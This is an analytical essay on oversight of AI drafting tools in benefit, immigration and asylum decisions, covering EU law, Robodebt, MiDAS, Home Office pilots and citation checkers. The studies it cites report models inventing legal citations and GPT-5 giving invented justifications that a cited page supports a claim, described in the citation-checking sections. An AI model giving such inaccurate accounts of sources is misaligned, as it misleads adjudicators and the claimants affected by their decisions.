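The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general logging duty. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". *Article 26* (European Commission) requires bodies that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell people when the systems make or help make decisions about them.

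These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as migration and access to essential services.

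Even then, the required log may not contain what Ms Lund needs. Article 12 requires the names of the people who verified a result only for certain biometric systems, so the log of a benefits tool could lawfully leave out the adjudicator's name. The log may also be gone by the time it is needed. The Buckeye Trust waited more than thirteen months for its second decision, and an agency that kept logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted the log by then. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory or narrow procedural task. An agency might claim this exemption for a program that only writes up a decision the adjudicator has already made.

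Lawyers and engineers disagree about how much the Act requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, and that logs should also record points of oversight and who was responsible for the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies instead on Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. On this reading, an ordinary log may satisfy Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of oversight. This seems the better reading, because the Act requires logs to name a human verifier only for biometric systems, and legislators who wanted this for every system would hardly have limited the requirement. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties.

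Some organisations point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy association IAPP. The article instead recommends a named reviewer with authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators' guidelines add that an organisation cannot avoid this rule through token human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. A 2025 UK statute similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Earlier guidance on AI from the UK's Information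 Commissioner warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

That warning goes further than the American or Canadian case law on signatures, because it gives the agency a reason to keep evidence of checking. But these rules protect people from automated decisions, so they may not apply when an adjudicator decides a case herself and lets a model write the reasons.

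Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, whether or not it uses AI. It sorts systems into four impact levels, and at the upper two a person must make the final decision. Departments must also document the decisions of their automated systems. If a covered system had played a part in Kémy Adé's case, these records would show who decided it, but not what material the officer opened.

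In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, 445 of which agencies had classed as high-impact. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency could argue that a drafting tool is not high-impact because the adjudicator makes the decision and the tool is only used to write the explanation.

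The US immigration courts, part of the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), show how little a claimant may be entitled to know about how a decision was drafted. In an August 2025 memo, listed in the courts' policy manual, EOIR gave its adjudicators general guidance on the parties' use of generative AI. The memo neither bans the technology nor requires anyone to disclose its use. Individual judges or courts may adopt their own standing orders, according to AILA's *EOIR Policy Memorandum (PM 25-40) on Use of Generative AI* (2025). A lawyer who files invented citations may face discipline, but the memo gives a migrant no right to learn whether a program drafted the judge's reasons.

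A claimant who suspects that an agency used a drafting tool could ask for the record of how its decision was drafted. ACUS recommended in January 2026 that agencies let parties to a hearing inspect the non-privileged material in their files, and that they design records for faster disclosure. The recommendation did not address drafting logs. Agencies usually treat drafts and internal notes as privileged, so Ms Lund might get back her own diary but no record of who read it.

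### Performing for the log

An adjudicator who knows that the system counts opened documents can open all six pages and sign without reading any of them. *Record Sufficiency* cites research in which some respondents said colleagues had adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them, after their organisations began keeping records for accountability. Most respondents who had noticed a change thought it was positive, so records are still worth keeping, but the people who design them need to be careful about what they count.

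Niu suggests mandatory delays before a person can approve a high-stakes draft. A system can withhold the signature button for three minutes, but the adjudicator can spend those minutes answering email. A better check would ask her for something she can get only by reading. For example, she could enter the weekly hours from the diary before she sees the draft. If she enters 38 and the draft gives 28, she has to find out why, and the record then contains some of her own work. This might take a couple of minutes per case. It would work for figures and dates, but not for a finding that a witness was not credible.

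A record can also show what the reviewer did with each source, instead of carrying one signature for the whole text. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes two staff members who reviewed an AI agent's reports on ten scholars. They opened the source of each finding before they accepted, edited or rejected it. Reviewers who know they are in a study work in very different conditions from those in a busy benefits office, but the method would have required Ms Lund's adjudicator to open the diary and accept or reject the 28 hours specifically.

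Quality reviewers can test whether adjudicators who open a document are using it to check the decision. They could check 500 decisions in which the adjudicator opened the key document, and 500 similar ones in which she did not, against the case files. If wrong facts are equally common in both groups, the adjudicators are probably opening documents for show. The cases have to be similar because adjudicators may open more documents in difficult cases.

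Caputo would treat an official who never overrides the system as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. How strong that evidence is depends on how many drafts the official has seen and how good they are. If 2 per cent of drafts contain an error, an adjudicator who catches every one still has about a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing to correct in her first 50. After 300 drafts the chance is roughly one in 430, and an auditor would be right to look at her files. Managers should not turn the override rate into a target, however, because an adjudicator who has to change one draft in fifty can do so with trivial edits, such as replacing "Mrs" with "Ms".

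## The view that drafting systems must be tested before use

With a good log, an auditor can trace every refusal that the same version of a tool drafted from a diary as long as Ms Lund's, but only after the letters have gone out. If the tool drafts 4,000 refusals a week and the first successful appeal takes six months, the agency will have issued about 104,000 by then. Some people therefore want agencies to find out, before using a drafting system on real cases, whether the law allows its built-in rules and how often its output is wrong.

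A lawyer can usually tell whether a system is lawful by reading the statute, but measuring its error rate requires running it on cases where the right answer is known. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed mainly on the law, while Michigan's MiDAS system produced fraud findings that were nearly all wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia pays working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

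Suppose a man earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other sixteen fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging his A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight he was on benefits. An officer who checked the debt against his file would find that the tax record was real and the division correct. The mistake is in the rule, because an average can't show what he earned in a particular fortnight.

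Before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. Early in 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief stating that the law might have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that it would not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that Morrison, by not asking why the advice had changed, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

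From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that the department had to prove a debt and that averaging income did not do so. The department accepted his rulings for the people concerned but kept averaging other people's income. It could do this because decisions at the tribunal's first level set no precedent and were not published. An appeal to the next level would have produced a public decision, but the department did not appeal. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended later that year.

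In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging alone was unlawful, and the department left the opinion as a draft. Victoria Legal Aid took the question to the Federal Court. The department reduced the first claimant's debt to zero before the court could rule. In November 2019 the government conceded in the second case that Deanna Amato's debt had no lawful basis.

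The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had promised in 2020 to repay about A$721 million, and it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. In September 2025, after the Commission had shown how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Australia has also replaced the tribunal, and the new one must publish decisions with significant implications for government policy or administration. This should make it harder for an agency to keep losing on the same point without the public knowing.

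### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' wage reports, sometimes spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's wages. When the figures differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply in time, the system could find that she had committed fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question. Many people had their wages garnished or their tax refunds seized before the errors came to light, according to *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in unemployment decisions.

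Claimants' lawyers sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then re-examined 22,427 of them and reversed about 93 per cent, or nearly 21,000. The result became public in December 2016. Ho and colleagues report that nearly 40,000 people were accused, while Afane and colleagues report that over 20,000 were falsely accused. The figures are compatible because the re-examination covered only some of the findings.

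In another group of findings, staff had played some part, but the agency still reported an error rate of about 44 per cent. The cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to staff involvement.

If the agency had checked just 30 of the automated findings at random in the first month, it would probably have found that about 28 were wrong. Instead, claimants had to sue. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the state, and in January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. Michigan had meanwhile refunded many of the people affected and cut its fraud penalties.

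### Evaluation as due process

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho and colleagues argue that an American agency probably breaks the law if it adopts an AI system without evaluating it. They argue that *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which supporters of quality review also cite, already implies a duty to evaluate, but that agencies have neglected this duty because nobody made it explicit. They add that adopting an unevaluated system is probably arbitrary under administrative law and probably violates government purchasing rules.

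An agency would have to find out whether the system or its own staff is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. This seems a fair test of automation, since the existing process also harms people. For much of 2020, more than a third of unemployment insurance applicants waited over a month for payment. But speed alone is not enough. One state claimed that its AI system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a large backlog in a month, but that doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

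To show that evaluation is practical, Ho and colleagues point to the Internal Revenue Service, which has evaluated its telephone help line even as machines took over part of the work. They also audited the chatbots that states offer to benefit claimants. They suggest that lawsuits, agency guidance, new legislation or purchasing contracts could each make evaluation compulsory.

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate in unusual cases, though. Suppose staff writers wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 carers, and a drafting tool wrongly refuses only 30. If all 30 had diaries longer than five pages, and only 60 of the 1,000 carers keep diaries that long, the tool wrongly refuses half of that group. An agency should therefore publish error rates for different kinds of case, including unusual ones.

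### A test with facts missing

Many legal tests for language models include all the facts needed to reach the right answer. Real files often have gaps, and an adjudicator who finds one should ask for more information before deciding. Afane and colleagues, including Daniel Ho, tested whether models would do the same.

They worked with Colorado's labour department and used its training materials for adjudicators to write 250 questions on unemployment insurance, covering matters such as why a worker quit or was dismissed. In 56 per cent of the questions, they withheld between one and four facts that the decision depended on, so the correct answer was "inconclusive". For instance, if a claimant quit after a pay cut, the decision under Colorado's rules depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected to it. A model that isn't told whether she objected should therefore not rule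 on her claim.

The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's document tool NotebookLM the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. With all the facts, they answered 84 to 90 per cent of the questions correctly. When facts were missing, they correctly withheld an answer only 15 per cent of the time on average, from 8 per cent for Claude and NotebookLM to 30 per cent for GPT. Claude declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. In a benefits office, a draft refusal made this way might still read well and cite the right statute.

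The 15 per cent figure partly reflects the instructions. The standard prompt called for a "clear determination" and did not mention that a case might be inconclusive. When the team told the models to hold back if critical information was missing, GPT's score on incomplete cases rose from 30 to 90 per cent, but its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent because it held back in cases it could have decided. In a benefits office, that would mean more requests for documents the agency doesn't need and longer waits for people who qualify.

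In the team's own method, called SPEC, a model retrieves the relevant guidance and lists everything the law requires for the decision. For each requirement, it then quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. Finally, it reviews these findings and decides whether the remaining gaps matter. SPEC got 89 per cent of both complete and incomplete cases right. When the researchers merged the final review into the previous step, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent.

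SPEC lets an adjudicator compare the quoted passages with the file instead of guessing what the model relied on. But it still ruled on about one in nine of the cases it should have left open. The researchers also created the gaps in the test cases by removing facts from complete stories, whereas real files contain vague statements and conflicting accounts. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that SPEC might do worse on those. They did not test it with adjudicators, so the study doesn't show whether SPEC improves their decisions. Researchers have studied human review separately, including in a randomised trial in Colorado.

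### The Home Office pilots

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, did test two drafting aids before using them widely. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the 2024 pilots, which compared staff who used each tool with colleagues who did not:

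| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Staff using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

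The department chose the offices because they were available, and staff logged their own cases. That is reasonable for a small pilot, but the offices may not be typical and the times staff recorded may be inaccurate.

Technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent of the summaries because they were inaccurate or had missing information, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore could not show what caseworkers would do with a bad summary, because they used only summaries that had passed the check.

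Even so, 23 per cent of the 26 survey respondents, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42 per cent thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, and some complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. For the policy search tool, 79 per cent of respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5 per cent, or about two people, were not.

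The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions because reviewers in a spot check approved a similar proportion with and without the tools. The published evaluation does not give the number of decisions they checked. Even if they had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot and approved 85 per cent in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about eight percentage points. The summaries could therefore have made decisions noticeably worse without the check revealing it.

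The evaluation also does not report an error rate for the policy search tool, only whether users trusted it and found its answers sufficient. It does not report how often caseworkers miss important facts when they read a transcript without a summary, so we can't tell whether 9 per cent is worse than that. The department interviewed 21 staff to find out whether they relied too heavily on the tools. Those who used the summaries said their decisions were unaffected, but people are not good judges of whether a tool has influenced their decisions.

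The 23 minutes were saved in reviewing the transcript, which took about a third less time with a summary. Illingworth argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That is probably too strong, because a caseworker may read the whole transcript once and use the summary to refresh her memory later. But caseworkers who read everything as carefully as before seem unlikely to save that much time. The department could settle this by measuring how long caseworkers keep the transcript open.

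### The rollout and the legal opinion

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring them closely afterwards. All asylum caseworkers had the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a report by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended.

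That April, members of Parliament asked Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, about the tools' accuracy. His written parliamentary answer of 20 April, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), gave error figures only from the pilots. Four days later an MP asked what the department was doing to keep incomplete or inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. Experts were still testing the policy search tool, and caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was "setting out" the same approach for the summary tool, which had gone into use the day before.

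In the pilot, specialists stopped bad summaries from reaching caseworkers, but none of these measures does that. The department now depends on the caseworker to notice errors when she reads the interview transcript, which she might skip because she has the summary. Norris also told Parliament that the department logs every question put to the tool and can audit the log. The log would show an auditor what a caseworker asked about a country, but not whether she read the transcript.

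In March, before the summary tool's full rollout, lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was probably unlawful in several respects. Their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, relies partly on a duty in English law to make reasonable enquiries before taking a decision. The lawyers argue that the Home Office risks breaching this duty if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the alternatives to them. Because a mistaken refusal can send someone back to torture, they also doubt that decisions based on unreliable summaries would be rigorous enough to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. No court has tested these arguments, and the lawyers worked only from published information.

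They also compared the tools with the government's AI Playbook, its February 2025 guidance for departments, and found that the Home Office was not following it in significant respects. Asked about the Playbook, Norris said that the department follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, treat this as an admission that the department did not follow the Playbook, which goes further than what he said. But his answer covers only the pilots. Both tools went into full use after the Playbook was published, and the department could have applied it then.

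The government's broader reply is that trained caseworkers decide asylum claims and the tools only help them navigate interviews and policy information. A Home Office spokesperson said this in October and added that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But a caseworker who makes the decision herself can still base it on a summary that left out the applicant's arrest.

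### Whether a test before launch predicts later use

Critics of testing before launch can point out that an agency learns little from a pilot about how a system will perform in ordinary use. The Home Office's later figures seem to support this. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that between April and July 2026 the department's experts checked 203 summaries, and 22 per cent failed. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again. If we count only those 30, the failure rate is about 15 per cent, still well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

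However, the rates are not directly comparable. In the pilot, a summary could fail because it lacked information. According to Illingworth, who quotes the department's reply to a freedom of information request, a summary now fails if reviewers find it doesn't help a caseworker get to know the case, or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot by itself make it fail. Some summaries that failed in the pilot might therefore pass now, while others might fail for being unhelpful. The department could make the figures comparable by having the same reviewers mark pilot and recent summaries without knowing which were which.

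The campaign group estimates that the department processed 70,000 cases in those four months. If each had a summary and 15 per cent of the summaries were unfit for use, about 10,500 case files contained an unfit summary. The error inbox received seven reports over a period of the same length, according to Illingworth. Caseworkers may have noticed many more errors and corrected them in their own notes, but the department can't learn from corrections it doesn't see. The new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the department has also stopped testing the policy search tool.

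These problems are a good reason to keep testing after launch, but they do little to justify skipping the test beforehand. Robodebt's averaging was unlawful from the start, so a proper legal opinion in 2015 would have remained valid until the legislation changed. MiDAS's errors were so common that even a crude test would have caught them. A pilot is much less informative about a tool that is right nine times out of ten, because the tool's error rate can change with the caseload, the model and its users' habits.

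Testing can also delay correct decisions. The Home Office had a backlog of around 100,000 asylum cases when it began the pilots, and another six months of tests might have made some applicants wait longer. A gradual rollout would reduce that delay. The department could give the tool to a few offices at a time, in random order, and pause if specialists found that more than an agreed share of summaries were wrong. It could also compare those offices with the ones still waiting for the tool, which became impossible when it gave the tool to everyone.

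A drafting system should be tested again when its underlying model changes. Bot Mutiny reports that both Home Office tools run on GPT-4 and that OpenAI told WIRED it would retire that model in January. The campaign group's documents name a later version, GPT-4o, and the Home Office has not publicly said which it uses. If it has to change models, it could run the transcripts behind the 203 checked summaries through the replacement and have its experts mark the results before any caseworker relies on them.

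## Can the text show that nobody checked it?

Testing a drafting tool before launch doesn't help an agency review decision letters it has already sent, and the agency may have no log of how they were drafted. Without one, an auditor who wants to know whether adjudicators checked the letters has only the letters themselves and the case files. Software can search the letters for invented citations, paragraphs copied from other cases, machine-written prose, and facts that don't match the case file.

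Any of these can lead an auditor to a decision that nobody read properly, but the mistake, or the resemblance the software found, is only indirect evidence that nobody checked it. That evidence is strong when the decision depends on a judgment that does not exist, and much weaker in most other cases.

### Looking up the citations

A citation checker first extracts every authority cited in the decision, along with any quotation and the claim the authority is meant to support. It looks up each reference in a legal database and compares the name, court and date there with those in the decision. It then searches the judgment for any quoted words. After these mechanical steps, a person or a language model reads the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim.

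Comparing the names matters because a citation can pair an invented case with a real reference. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page number belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program that looked up only the numbers would have found a real judgment and accepted the citation.

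Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 versions were invented or had a name and reference that did not match. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, the newest version tested. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. These rates exclude real cases that the model described wrongly, so the full share of bad citations must be higher.

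Models do far worse when they have to recall a particular case from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models this way, and the best scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the right citation. On these tasks, 20 of the 21 gave a misleading answer more than 94 per cent of the time. A model that chooses its own citations can stick to cases it knows well, which probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. When an adjudicator asks a chatbot for a case on a narrow point, the task is closer to Chen's test.

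Commercial legal research tools search a database before they answer, which should reduce fabrication. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of questions about federal court cases. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did better in another well-known test, giving false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. But that test dates from May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that both companies have since released new products.

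A newer comparison, Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), tested three specialist tools and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions in July 2025. All four scored about 80 per cent for accuracy, and the specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. Because that score combines relevance with validity, it doesn't show how often the tools invented citations. Vals also let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. An agency will have to measure for itself how often its own tool invents or misdescribes authorities.

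Misdescribing real cases may be the larger problem in tools of this kind. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite real cases for principles those cases do not contain. That is one lawyer's experience, but court records suggest the same problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them (42 per cent), somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that checking whether the authority exists would not catch.

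### What a failed lookup proves

A program may fail to find a real judgment because the database it searches is incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a software check of 40,840 academic and legal citations produced by language models. The software found 21.7 per cent of them, classed 42.9 per cent as fabricated, and could not settle the other 35.4 per cent. If CourtListener, a free American database, had no match for a legal citation, the researchers recorded it as unverifiable rather than fabricated. They also note that a gap in the databases can make a real citation look false, but not the reverse.

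Some checkers are too quick to treat a citation they cannot find as false. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener did not return. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 65.9 per cent of them false, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, labelled 25 per cent false. This should be less of a problem in Canada, where a free public database has nearly every court judgment since 2001. Tribunal decisions can be harder to find. Terry Carney's rulings against Robodebt were real but unpublished, so a checker would have flagged any decision that cited them.

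People also make typing mistakes. Liu and colleagues' checking software found more than ten citation errors in briefs lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An auditor should therefore search for a cited case by name and by the words quoted from it before calling it invented.

Once the auditor has ruled out these explanations, an invented authority is about the best evidence the text alone can provide. But somebody may still have checked the facts carefully.

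Finding no invented citations is much weaker evidence about whether anyone checked the decision, and it will probably become weaker still. A drafting tool can look up its own citations and delete the ones it cannot find before the adjudicator sees the draft. Claimants would benefit, since fewer would receive a refusal that cites invented law. But the clearest sign of an unread draft would disappear from decisions, even if adjudicators read no more carefully than before.

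### Does the source support the claim?

To measure how well software catches different kinds of false citation, Liu and colleagues altered citations in real appeal briefs and added statements about cases that language models had got wrong. Their best system at finding errors used GPT-5, which could search databases and read judgments over as many as 30 steps:

| Error | How a checker can find it | Share GPT-5 caught |
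|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the reference | Over 80% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Compare the name in the database | Over 80% |
| The page is wrong | Read the cited page | 52.8% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | Search the judgment for the exact words | 95.2% |
| The decision misdescribes the ruling | Read the judgment and compare the meaning | 83.2% |

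These rates overstate how well the checkers work. Of the 300 added statements, 258 described the case wrongly, so a checker that flagged every statement would have scored well on them. Only 40.8 per cent of GPT-5's flags were real errors. For another system, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, 76.1 per cent of flags were real errors, but it found only 62.8 per cent of the errors. The researchers had also put errors into half of the excerpts from briefs. If errors are rarer in an agency's decisions, a larger share of the flags will be false.

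The score for wrong pages was low partly because the databases often lack page numbers. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, avoided this problem in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) by giving the models the text of the cited page. He took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100 per cent of the substitutions. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 per cent of the changes in opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs.

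A wrong page number seldom hurts a claimant, but the way the models missed these errors is worrying. In one example, the decision quoted a rule that courts must read statements in context, and Verma had changed the citation to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, with the justification that the page "explicitly says" something it does not. About two thirds of the GPT-5 misses he examined included a similar invented justification. When a missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92 per cent of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors.

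The models apparently accepted a source because it was on the right subject. That would be dangerous in a dispute like the Marhabba tax case, where an official cited *NKAS Service* against the taxpayer even though the court in *NKAS Service* had ruled for a taxpayer.

Stricter models raise more false alarms. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of sound citations but caught only 36.5 per cent of citations to the wrong page. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 34.9 per cent and caught 60.6 per cent. At those rates, if an agency's decisions contained 300,000 sound citations, Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about 12,300 false alarms and GPT-4o about 104,700. When Verma told the models to confirm that the page itself supported the claim, they caught more errors and raised more false alarms.

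Demir tested what models do when no suitable authority is available. He showed them a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several rulings the court was citing. He had removed the right ruling from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so the correct response to those was "none". Six ordinary language models still chose a ruling in 38 to 86 per cent of them. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev, the most cautious of the four, chose a ruling in 30 per cent of the questions where the right one had been removed, and answered "none" in 26 per cent of the questions where it was available.

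He found that he could halve the best language model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed. An agency could do the same and have a person read the citations on which the models disagree. Decision models cost a few cents per thousand questions, so the main expense would be the person's time.

If the person confirms that a source does not support the claim, the decision is wrong on that point, but the adjudicator may have read the source and misunderstood it. An auditor would want to see several such errors in one decision, or one too obvious for a reader to miss, before concluding that nobody had opened the source.

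### Repeated wording

Adjudicators can also sign text that came from somebody else's case. A program can look for this by dividing each decision into short overlapping sequences of words. If the sequences are five words long, "Your care diary records 28 hours" contains two of them, "Your care diary records 28" and "care diary records 28 hours". Two decisions that share many sequences probably share a source, because people rarely repeat that many five-word sequences by accident.

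The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sequences two documents share by the number of distinct sequences across both. Suppose one refusal has 400 distinct sequences, another has 420, and they share 360. Together they have 400 + 420 − 360 = 460 distinct sequences, because the shared ones count only once. Their similarity is 360/460, or 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This program measures overlap exactly, whereas a citation checker can miscount invented citations, but the overlap is hard to interpret. A score of 0.78 would be strong evidence of copying between two student essays, but it is ordinary for two refusals of the same benefit, which should describe the law in the same words and give the same instructions for appealing. If an agency told its adjudicators to lower the score, their letters would vary more and probably contain more legal errors.

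The auditor should therefore remove the standard text first. If the agency has kept its templates, the program can delete every sequence that appears in them. Otherwise, it can treat as standard any sequence found in more than, say, 1 per cent of decisions. The comparison then covers only what the adjudicator, or whoever wrote the draft, added for the individual case.

In the example above, suppose that 350 of the 360 shared sequences come from the template. Without them, the first refusal has 50 sequences left and the second has 70, and they share 10. Their similarity falls to 10/110, or 0.09, which is no cause for concern. If only 300 come from the template, the refusals have 100 and 120 left and share 60. The similarity is then 60/160, or 0.38, and the auditor should read both files to find out why the two claimants have so much of their story in common.

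Decisions may repeat the same text for a good reason. In one of the Canadian visa cases, members of a family received nearly the same reasons because they had filed the same documents. An adjudicator may also reuse a clear paragraph of her own after checking that it fits the new case. Copying becomes strong evidence of an unchecked draft when the shared passage includes a fact that is true of one claimant and false of the other. The auditor has to read the case files to establish this.

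Removing the standard text can also hide errors, because a wrong sentence in a template appears in thousands of decisions and the program will discard it as standard. Somebody should read the discarded text separately, which does not take long because each passage needs reading only once. The auditor can also check how much text is left in each decision. If all but a dozen of a refusal's 400 sequences are standard, the refusal may contain little about the claimant beyond her name and application date.

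Jaccard similarity works badly when one document is much longer than the other. Suppose an adjudicator copies all 400 sequences in her decision from a written argument that contains 10,000. The score is 400/10,000, or 0.04. The auditor should instead divide the number of shared sequences by the number in the decision, which gives 1. This measure would suit a case like *Cojocaru*, where the trial judge copied most of his reasons from one side's argument. It would also suit a second refusal that an officer may have copied from the first.

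A collection of 100,000 decisions contains about 5 billion pairs, but programs can compare short numerical fingerprints of the texts and examine only the pairs that look alike. This method will miss most drafts from a language model, because they seldom repeat the same sentence.

### AI-text detectors

A detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from examples of human and machine writing. Official prose is hard for both kinds to classify, because standard legal wording is predictable whoever wrote it.

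Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if machine-written decisions are rare. Suppose a model wrote 2 per cent of an agency's 100,000 decisions. A detector that catches 90 per cent of machine-written text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text would give these results:

| | Decisions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a machine | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Written by a person | 98,000 | 4,900 |
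| Total | 100,000 | 6,700 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are correct, or 27 per cent. An agency that disciplined the signers of flagged decisions would accuse an innocent person nearly three times out of four. If a model had written half of the decisions, about 95 per cent of the flags would be correct, but the agency would presumably already know that it uses a drafting tool and wouldn't need a detector to find out.

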